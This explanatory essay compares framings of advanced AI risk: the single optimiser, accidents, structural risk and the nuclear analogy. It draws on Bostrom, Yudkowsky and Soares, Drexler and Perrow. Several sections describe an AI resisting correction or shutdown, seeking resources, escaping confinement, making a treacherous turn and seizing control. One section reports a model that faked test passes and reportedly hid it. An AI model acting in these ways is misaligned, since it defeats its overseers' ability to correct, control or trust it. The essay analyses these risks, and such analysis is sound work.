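# How framings of advanced AI risk shape which failure modes receive attention

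## What a framing of AI risk is, and the main ones in use

Advanced AI is a loose name for systems that match or exceed skilled people across a wide range of work. The debate about its risks concerns two levels of very large-scale harm, catastrophic and existential. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, and an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. People who agree that the risk is serious still disagree about what kind of danger it is. Some picture a machine that escapes control, while others picture an industrial accident, a reckless race between companies, or a new atomic bomb. The danger they expect affects what they examine, such as the machine's goals if they expect an escape or the developer's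 safety procedures if they expect an accident.

Each of these pictures is a framing, a way of describing a danger that picks out its cause, its typical course and who should act. The concept comes from research on news and politics. In *Framing*, a translation of a 1993 article, Entman (2015) says that writers frame a situation by selecting some aspects of it and making them stand out, in order to promote a particular "problem definition, causal interpretation, moral evaluation, and/or treatment recommendation" (English wording as reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). His example is American foreign news during the Cold War, in which reporters presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheist aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy. He adds that a frame's omissions can matter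 as much as what it includes.

The wording of a news report about a road crash can change whom readers blame and which remedies they support. When a driver hits and kills a pedestrian, one reporter might treat the death as a single episode and describe what the pedestrian was doing. Another might describe the road and add a line such as "This is the tenth fatal collision this year", sample wording from Pedal Love's *From Victim Blaming to Solutions Media Tip Sheet* (2023). Both stories can be accurate. Tara Goddard and three colleagues gave people differently worded reports of a crash and asked who bore responsibility. According to Hannigan (2021), in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*, readers who saw crash statistics and a description of the roadway shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road. They also gave more support to lower speed limits and changes in street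 design. Their support for an educational campaign fell, according to the researchers' own account in Streetsblog USA's *Hey, Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019).

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system, or the organisation running it, can go wrong, so it is narrower than a framing. Many failure modes are already familiar from engineering and organisations, such as a misconfiguration, a skipped check or overreliance on a tool. A threat model describes how such steps could lead from the present to the harm. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build a powerful system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. A framing can remain in use for a long time without either model, and Shah acknowledges in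 his slides that the field did not yet have compelling examples of threat models.

### Five pictures of the danger

In the single-optimiser picture, one AI far more capable than people consistently pursues a wrong goal and takes control. An optimiser is a system that selects whichever actions best serve its goal. The cause is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. The takeover may be abrupt, and nobody can correct anything afterwards, so either the developers have to prevent it beforehand or governments have to stop them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established research organisation, holds a strong version of this view. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) describe the remedy in MIRI's manifesto as a coordinated international response that halts AI development or regulates it strictly.

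In the accident model, faults, interactions and human error in complex systems cause harm that no person or machine intends. Problems may build for years through ignored alarms and postponed repairs before the accident itself unfolds in hours. Prevention falls to engineers, operators and inspectors, who can use the methods they already apply to aircraft and reactors.

Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives, competition and power among people and institutions, even if no system malfunctions and nobody misuses one. For example, two companies might each prefer another month of testing but skip it because each expects the other to. One company can do little about this alone; preventing it takes rules that bind all competitors. Structural harm often builds slowly, which is why some writers distinguish decisive risk, a single abrupt event, from accumulative risk, many smaller harms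 that weaken society until it cannot recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power and mass unemployment among the accumulative risks. But structural harm can also be sudden, as when competitive pressure leads to a war that begins overnight.

The nuclear analogy is a group of comparisons that use nuclear weapons, nuclear power or their governance as a model for AI. People who compare AI to weapons expect harm from states that race for an advantage and then use it or make a mistake, perhaps within minutes. They want a few governments to prevent this through treaties, inspection and control of scarce materials. People who compare AI to power stations hold a view close to the accident model and want a licensing authority.

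Other people regard AI as an ordinary technology, however useful or disruptive. On this view, most harm comes from ordinary failures and from people misusing the tools. The harm spreads about as fast as organisations adopt the tools, and regulators, courts and employers can deal with it much as they dealt with harm from earlier machinery. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, grant that history offers some support, since aviation, medicine and finance all developed standards and institutions for managing hazards. They reply that this record shows adaptation is possible, but doesn't settle whether it will be adequate for AI or come soon enough.

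Views on AI risk can also be grouped in other ways. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a list of four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that faster development is good), immediate societal risks, and a balance of risks. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical scholars of present harms. Such lists sort people largely by how worried they are and when they expect harm, and are less useful for identifying what would have to fail for that harm to occur.

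### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, writers on AI policy commonly divided the risks into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, especially with malicious intent, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. They argued that policy then focuses there too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. They proposed adding a structural perspective.

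Structural risk differs from misuse and accident risk in how much it depends on any one person's behaviour. Removing a malicious user should reduce the risk of misuse, and a more patient engineer should reduce the risk of an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing any one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They illustrate this with the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading, the trains ran exactly as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced states into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

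After a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, commentators first blamed brittle vision software, which would make the crash a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Better software would address the problem commentators first identified, but the investigators' findings call for regulation and legal liability that change the incentives of engineers under pressure.

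The Uber crash is both an accident and a structural failure. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone sensibly concludes that structure is more useful as a way of looking at risks than as a separate category of risk. On that reading, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

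Some researchers would drop the older distinction between accident and misuse. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that "accident" makes a painfully obvious risk sound unpredictable and puts too little blame on developers. Shah replied in the comments that people can call something an accident and still blame someone for it, as they do with Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger conceded the point about blame, but his objection concerned remedies as well as the word's connotations. He still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

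Overlapping categories direct attention because organisations use them to divide up work. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm under four headings:

- misuse, where the user is the adversary;
- misalignment, which they define narrowly as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent;
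- mistakes, where the system does not know that its actions will cause harm;
- structural risks, which no change to one person or one system would have prevented.

The paper states that its headings are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and it puts mistakes and structural risks out of scope. Its reasons are that standard safety engineering should make severe harm from mistakes much less likely, and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. These reasons are sound, but a case like Uber's, which involved a disabled safety device in a company under pressure, would fall mostly outside the paper's scope.

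The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to unreliable software. The 2026 edition also narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly because a United Nations panel was to take up broader concerns.

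### Why one safeguard does not cover every route

The analysis that Sienicki and Sienicki published in October 2026 gives the clearest reason not to rely on a single framing of AI risk. They trace four mechanisms that could contribute to catastrophe. All four involve the system's capability, its access to the outside world, and the weakness of the safeguards around it, but their other factors differ.

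| Mechanism | How the harm starts | Additional factors | Safeguards that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The system departs from its intended objectives or limits | Autonomy, persistence, strategic skill, degree of misalignment | Alignment, evaluation, containment, intervention |
| Harmful use | A person supplies a harmful aim, which the system may follow accurately | Severity of the misuse | Access controls, authorisation, limits on assistance |
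| Organisational failure | Locally reasonable decisions combine badly | Vulnerability of the organisation | Clear roles and real powers to intervene |
| Competitive deployment | Developers or states fear that rivals will get ahead | Pressure to deploy | Liability, shared standards, coordination |

A perfectly obedient model would remove the risk of a model disobeying people, but not the risk of misuse, because a malicious user wants the model to obey. Misuse is also a problem for any formula that multiplies all the risk factors together, because such a formula gives zero risk whenever autonomy is zero, even though a person can do serious harm with a system that never acts on its own.

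Sienicki and Sienicki also separate abrupt routes from gradual ones. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and E a permanent existential outcome: extinction, irreversible collapse or lasting human disempowerment. Let Q be the probability of avoiding every such outcome once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term covers, for instance, a society that gradually hands over decisions to AI systems until it can no longer take them back. Anyone who considers only sudden disasters is treating that term as zero, usually without arguing for it.

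The equation only organizes the factors, which have no measured values, so the analysis doesn't show which mechanism is the most dangerous. The four mechanisms also aren't independent, because competitive pressure often causes harm by weakening evaluation or widening access, and it then contributes to the other three. The analysis does show that evidence for one mechanism can't simply count as evidence for another.

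### Three claims that the debate runs together

Someone who says that a framing "dominates" or "distorts" the discussion of AI may be making a claim about whether it describes the danger correctly, whether it changes what people notice, or whether it affects funding, research and law. Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the others, since a false framing can attract a great deal of funding and most readers may be unmoved by a true one.

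Whether a description is correct depends on how machines and organisations behave, and the evidence includes the history of comparable technologies, incident records, and experiments on models. One experimental measure is error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts rather than from a consistent wrong tendency. The single-optimiser picture assumes a system that steadily pursues a wrong goal, so a high share would count against applying the picture to the model tested, though it could not settle how later models will behave. Expert surveys are less direct evidence, because they record the informed judgement of people who learned the subject through one framing or another.

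Claims about what people notice need to be tested with experiments on people, such as the crash study. Entman cites a more famous example by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked participants to choose a response to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described the safe option as saving 200 lives, 72 percent chose it; when they described the same option as resulting in 400 deaths, 22 percent did. A close reading of manifestos cannot replace such experiments because, as Entman warns, finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it affects the audience's thinking.

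The third claim, about institutions, is the hardest to test. It includes the distraction claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which existential-risk narratives raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms. The review rightly treats this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. Testing that requires counts of papers, grants and press coverage, the text of laws, and preferably some record of the decisions behind them. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that AI narratives narrow the policies governments consider, but they compare only one text from each of three camps. This can show what each camp recommends, but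 not whether the recommendations influenced any government. They also credit critics of present harms with informing the European Union's AI Act, which counts somewhat against the idea that attention to existential risk has kept those critics from influencing laws. Even a strong correlation between a framing and a budget would leave the direction of influence uncertain, since funders may favour a framing because it suits work they already wanted to support.

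## Arguments for a single powerful optimiser as the central danger

The best-known illustration of the single-optimiser picture comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The machine's programmers mean well but make a mistake when they design its goals. It bears nobody any malice, but it resists every attempt to correct the mistake and turns first the Earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

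*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) offers two theses to explain why a highly intelligent machine might keep a goal as stupid as making paperclips, and why pursuing that goal could kill people. The first is about which goals an intelligent machine could have, and the second is about what it would do to achieve them.

### Why a harmless goal could be dangerous

The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else, which would make it an instrumental goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis is fairly modest under that definition, because an agent can be very good at planning without having worthwhile goals.

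Some people object to the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that the thesis could survive even if such truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a machine could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Neither version implies that a bad goal is likely. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns what is logically possible and leaves open how hard it would be to give a machine any particular goal. He makes a separate claim about engineering, that a goal like calculating the decimals of pi is probably easier to build in than human values are.

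The instrumental convergence thesis explains why such a goal might still threaten people. Some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would have reason to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, meaning protection of the final goal itself, because an agent with a new goal will stop serving the old one;
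- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning produces better decisions;
- technological perfection, because better tools get more of what the agent values from the same inputs;
- resource acquisition, because almost any project can use more matter and energy.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoids the word, noting that people file tax returns without a drive to do so. An agent would pursue these goals only where they helped, and he lists exceptions. For example, an agent with reliable expert advisers may gain little from becoming cleverer, and one that needs partners may change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

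Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate decimals of pi, and more computers would let it calculate more of them. People take up matter that it could turn into computers, and they might switch it off. While people are stronger, its best plan may be to cooperate with them. But once it expects more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Because its behaviour can change with its opportunities while its goal stays the same, a weak system's good conduct is poor evidence of how it would behave with more power.

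### How one machine could win

A system with a motive to seize resources does little harm if it is too weak to act on it. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, partly because the machine could design better hardware and improve its own code. Even if its makers confined the first superintelligence to a computer with only a text link to the outside, it might persuade them to release it. It might also face no rival and be able to block any interference. Bostrom later called this position a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world.

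This step in the argument depends on how quickly intelligence turns into physical power. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI wants people to think harder about what building such technologies would take. That seems fair, because the size of the lead depends on experiments and factories as well as thinking speed.

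*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) restates the case for a general audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that sufficiently intelligent AIs will develop goals that conflict with ours, and that people would lose the resulting contest badly. Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents their central claim as a prediction that, by default, people will build superhuman AI and lose control of it.

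Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wrong goal would come from training, rather than from a programmer writing it down as in the paperclip story. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of their book's online supplement, describes AIs as "grown, not crafted". Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, including cheating that the trainers fail to catch. Their example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that it also hid what it had done. Nobody at Anthropic wanted this, so the example shows that training can produce behaviour the designers oppose, but it is much weaker evidence that training produces a single goal that a system would pursue for years.

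### What the conclusion depends on

A Lawfare review of the book objects that it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Even if alignment turns out to be very hard, concluding that a misaligned machine would take over permanently also requires assuming that it has a coherent long-term goal, that it has a large lead over everyone who could stop it, and that people get no second chance.

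*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) observes that Bostrom's defence of orthogonality relies on stable, overwhelming final goals, and that he supposes only that a superintelligence *could* have them. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that people, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal, so the argument that an agent protects its goal need not apply to them. He recommended that designers give a superintelligence one explicit top goal, because it would then preserve a friendly goal. A superintelligence designed this way would also preserve a mistaken goal.

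The argument from instrumental convergence is much weaker for a system without a coherent goal, because resources and power are useful as means only while the system keeps the goal they serve. A powerful but inconsistent system might steal money in one session and report the theft in the next. It could still do enormous damage, perhaps by wrecking a power grid, but this would look more like an industrial accident than a planned campaign, and the system would not defend its gains. Researchers have begun to measure how consistently current models fail, and a later section covers their results.

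The argument is simplest if one system has a large lead, and Bostrom concedes that competition complicates it. An agent among others of similar power may find no worthwhile way to acquire more resources, and he says that uncertainty about powerful rivals may importantly qualify his examples. A paperclip maximiser with equally powerful rivals would have reasons to bargain, keep its promises and hide its intentions. People might recruit other systems to watch it. The danger would then resemble organised crime or great-power rivalry, in which an aggressor can still cause a catastrophe but can't simply dictate the outcome.

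Yudkowsky and Soares's argument can hold even if no single AI is ahead of all the others, as long as the AIs together have a lead over humanity and don't restrain one another on humanity's behalf. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another part of the supplement, they consider the proposal that several superintelligences could police one another. They answer that nobody knows how to make any of these AIs care about people, and that such a scheme would have to work the first time.

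If people could always switch off and repair a misaligned superintelligence, its developers would investigate, change their methods and try again, as engineers do after other failures. The case for a single optimiser as the central danger therefore depends on a failure that nobody survives or reverses. The philosopher Toby Ord includes this condition in his definition of an existential catastrophe, which he describes as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, objects that the definition leaves out accumulative risk, which a later section discusses.

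### Why small failures may be poor preparation

Yudkowsky and Soares's best argument is for the assumption that there is no second chance. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide AI development into two periods: Before, when no AI could kill everyone even if it preferred to, and After, when one or more AIs could. All the testing that people can survive happens Before, but alignment has to hold After.

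Proponents of this view compare testing an AI before it is powerful to testing a co-worker, Bob, before making him dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his position. But the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do in command of an army.

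A developer might try to avoid the problem by convincing an AI that it has a real chance to take over, then training it not to take that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI unintelligent enough to be fooled, which is not the kind that poses the danger. A developer might instead inspect the AI's internal workings to predict what it would do. That prediction would rest on a theory of how the AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and nobody could have tested the theory in the conditions where it would need to hold. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a theory to Newtonian mechanics, which succeeded in many domains but would fail an engineer who used it to send a payload at close to the speed of light. The signs of its limits were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

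A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty by itself, because people would still have to generalise from survivable failures to fatal ones. The argument therefore doesn't require Bostrom's jump within days.

Gradual progress could still make the generalisation easier. Systems that are nearly capable of a takeover would presumably have real opportunities to steal money, sabotage research or copy themselves, and developers should learn something from how they behave. Another commenter, discussing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement *The Problem*, considers a three-year period in which people work with AIs near human level, and judges that takeover then looks "3x less likely". That figure is one person's guess, but the reasoning is sensible. Yudkowsky and Soares establish that a final gap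 exists between tests and reality, but not how wide it must be. Engineers have sometimes crossed such gaps, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge when discussing the designers of space probes, though they credit those successes to a depth of theory that AI research lacks.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked, the engineer K. Eric Drexler doubts that advanced AI needs to be an agent with a long-term goal. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, treats superintelligent capability as a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing an engine or building new services. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that agents "are not central, they are products".

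Translation is his clearest example. An excellent translator might need to know psychology, history and chemistry, and a machine translator could know far more about them than any person. Its task would still be only to translate the text it was given, and acquiring a power station or resisting an upgrade would not improve the translation. If developers also penalise wasted computation, training should remove abilities that the task doesn't need.

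Drexler accepts the orthogonality thesis and uses it to argue that instrumental convergence has limits. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that is soon finished. He also argues that rapid progress doesn't require a machine that rewrites itself. Researchers can automate AI research one task at a time, with each improvement speeding up the next, without any one system taking charge of the process. People can ask competing systems for plans and use other systems to criticise those plans. Drexler argues that secret collusion would be hard among many systems with different roles and information.

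Even a small goal, however, can lead an agent to seek resources without limit. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could keep recounting them, gathering resources for ever more tests. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent starts with a 1 percent doubt about its count and each check halves that doubt. Successive checks gain it 0.5 percentage points, then 0.25, then 0.125, with the gains shrinking but never reaching zero. The agent never stops if checking has no downside, but it stops after the third check if it counts each one as a loss of 0.1 points. Bostrom likewise says the behaviour arises only where extra resources have no relevant downside for the agent. He and Drexler therefore disagree less about the theory than their conclusions suggest. The remaining dispute is over whether developers can reliably make systems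 take such downsides into account through training.

Critics usually reply to Drexler that someone will combine the services into an agent. He grants in his report that combinations of services could do anything a unified agent could, that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people may deliberately build systems to maximise money. But he expects people to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because such decisions rarely need machine speed and people can evaluate advice before acting on it.

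Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) gives reasons why a company might replace separate AI services with a single agent. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice or on another AI's execution of it. It may then merge its services into one system and tell that system to maximise shareholder value. Someone also has to choose which services work on which problem, and an AI that did this well would need broad knowledge and long-term plans. Ngo thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He reports that Drexler agrees about the danger of the shareholder-value system and considers it more relevant than other threat models.

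Commercial pressure supports Ngo's side. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that systems that act for themselves will have an economic advantage over systems that only inform human decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI companies are building agents on purpose because customers want them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of his view, Drexler says instead that today's "agentic" products mostly organise bounded tasks, and that the instrumental convergence argument is often correct under conditions that developers can choose to avoid.

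Drexler is right that high capability doesn't by itself imply an open-ended goal. This weakens the claim that a single optimiser is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about whether someone will build one, since a company can remove the limits from a bounded system whenever that looks profitable. Researchers who adopt his model would instead study which combinations of services are dangerous, keep planners separate from critics, and limit the time and resources for each task.

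### What to work on first

On the single-optimiser picture, failures that people can correct are a low priority because they do limited harm and fixing them may teach little about the failure people can't correct. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks is a nuisance to programmers, but they can rewrite the code. Yudkowsky and Soares are interested in the cheating mainly as a symptom of how developers make AIs.

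It is consistent to treat small failures as evidence of the danger while denying that they prepare anyone for the large one. If a training method fails on weak systems, that is a good reason to distrust it on strong ones, but its success on weak systems doesn't show that it will keep working. Someone who accepts this asymmetry will find little reassurance in a long record of repaired faults.

The most direct priority under this view is to solve alignment before building a superintelligence. Researchers also need ways to detect goals that a system's behaviour doesn't reveal, such as methods for reading its internal states, because a system with the wrong goal could behave well until it was able to win (a "treacherous turn"). Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can validate these methods in time. They call for an immediate halt to development and provide a draft treaty online. Proposals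 to ban superintelligence are discussed further in the section on research, press coverage and safety rules.

Someone can accept the same picture of the danger and still reject the halt. In 2003, Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought someone would probably build it eventually, and that it could protect people from other dangers, such as wars fought with advanced nanotechnology. He and the later advocates of a halt agree about what a misaligned superintelligence would do. Which policy is better depends on how long a halt could last, how difficult alignment is, and what other catastrophes might happen meanwhile.

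### When a rare total loss outweighs frequent small ones

Kasirzadeh lists several meanings of "risk", one of which is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its consequence (the expected loss). This definition explains why some people prioritise a catastrophe that has never happened over failures that happen every week.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that ordinary AI failures cause 200 fatal incidents a year and that each kills 50 people. Over 20 years they kill

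200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 people.

Suppose also that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all 8 billion people, and let p be the probability that this happens within the same 20 years. The expected loss is 8 billion × p lives.

| Invented value of p | Expected deaths from total loss | Expected deaths from ordinary failures | Larger expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80,000,000 | 200,000 | Total loss, by a factor of 400 |
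| 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 200,000 | Ordinary failures, by a factor of 25 |

The ranking flips at a probability of 1 in 40,000, which is a low threshold. Suppose the catastrophe requires a coherent goal, a large lead and no second chance, and someone gives each condition a 3 percent probability, given the ones before it. The product is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or about 1 in 37,000, so the total loss still ranks slightly higher. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent lowers the threshold further. If they add up to a hundred times as many lives as the present population, it falls to roughly 1 in 4 million. A sceptic who wants to reverse the ranking on these numbers has to argue that the probability is very small, not just that the scenario is doubtful.

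But where to spend the next year's effort depends on how much of a risk the effort would remove, as well as on the size of the risk. Ngo uses this point to argue for work on unified agents. Cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 percent risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. The same arithmetic can favour work on ordinary failures. In the invented example with p at 1 in 100, suppose a budget could either halve the deaths from ordinary failures, saving 100,000 people, or pay for alignment research. If the research removes a hundredth of the risk of total loss, it saves 800,000 people in expectation and is clearly the better choice. If it removes a thousandth, it saves 80,000, and the money is better spent on preventing ordinary failures, even though the total loss is still 400 times larger in expectation.

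Engineers can measure their progress on ordinary failures by counting the incidents that remain. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can fully test alignment under the conditions that matter, alignment researchers have no comparable way to tell how much of the risk they have removed, if any.

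## Accident theory and the lesson of Three Mile Island

The accident model comes from the study of power stations, aircraft and chemical plants. Much of the theory began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. That accident is also a test of the criticism that attention to a dramatic failure makes people neglect ordinary ones. American regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe, but the reactor overheated because a valve stuck open.

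### How a stuck valve destroyed a reactor

The accident began at four in the morning on 28 March with "an extremely small and unimportant malfunction", as John Kemeny (1979) puts it in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*. Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, chaired the official inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

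According to the Commission, pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took this to mean it had closed, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the lost water. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit. That level can rise even while the reactor is losing water through this valve. They feared the system would fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the core, which holds the fuel, uncovered for long periods. The Commission concluded that if the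 operators had left the pumps at full flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The metal cladding failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods, and about half the core melted, according to later estimates. However, only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while about 7.5 million stayed in the cooling circuit.

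### Why Perrow called the accident normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the organisational side of the accident for the Commission, and published his explanation in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). His explanation grew into normal accident theory, which concerns two properties of a system. In an interactively complex system, separate failures can affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few substitutes, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. *Accidents, Normal* gives examples of each combination of the two properties.

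| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Complex interactions | Nuclear plant, chemical plant | University |
| Linear interactions | Dam | Assembly line, post office |

Perrow argues that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, some accidents are inevitable even if everyone does their job well. He calls these system accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, although they may be very rare. A dam can fail disastrously, but it is not complex, so engineers can trace the failure to one broken part. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. At Three Mile Island, Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and the operators could have handled any one of them alone.

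If Perrow is right, trying harder won't make the most dangerous systems safe enough. He recommends that society abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. Redesign is sometimes possible. For example, air traffic control became more loosely coupled once new rules and equipment let controllers keep aircraft apart on narrow routes.

The theory covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. Perrow says that Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the Bhopal chemical disaster were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Failures of single components are far more common than system accidents. Perrow thinks organisations could prevent these failures but often don't, because they are under pressure to produce, investigators find it convenient to blame operators, and the public bears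 much of the loss.

### The reply from reliable organisations

Perrow argued that a dangerous system needs central control if it is tightly coupled, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. If it is also complex, it needs local control too, because the people nearest a fault may be the only ones who understand it. He doubted that one organisation could have both kinds of control.

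Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied by studying organisations that seemed to manage it, such as the crews of aircraft carriers. These high-reliability organisations train constantly, watch for small signs of trouble and let people close to a problem make decisions. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) explain in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that this could escape the dilemma because a strong common culture centralises the goals while decisions remain local. Perrow cites a study in which Scott Sagan compared the two theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found high-reliability theory inadequate.

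Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the theories by looking at change over time. A good safety record makes people complacent. Crews find shortcuts that work, and their practice slowly drifts from the written procedure. This does little harm until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again and they find that they no longer can. High-reliability theory would then describe the years before the drift, and Perrow's theory the accident after it. This is plausible, but it makes high-reliability theory hard to refute, because its defenders can say after any accident that the organisation had already stopped being reliable.

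Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to treating reliability and safety as the same thing. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software probably read a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both did what their specifications required, so making either more reliable would not have saved the craft.

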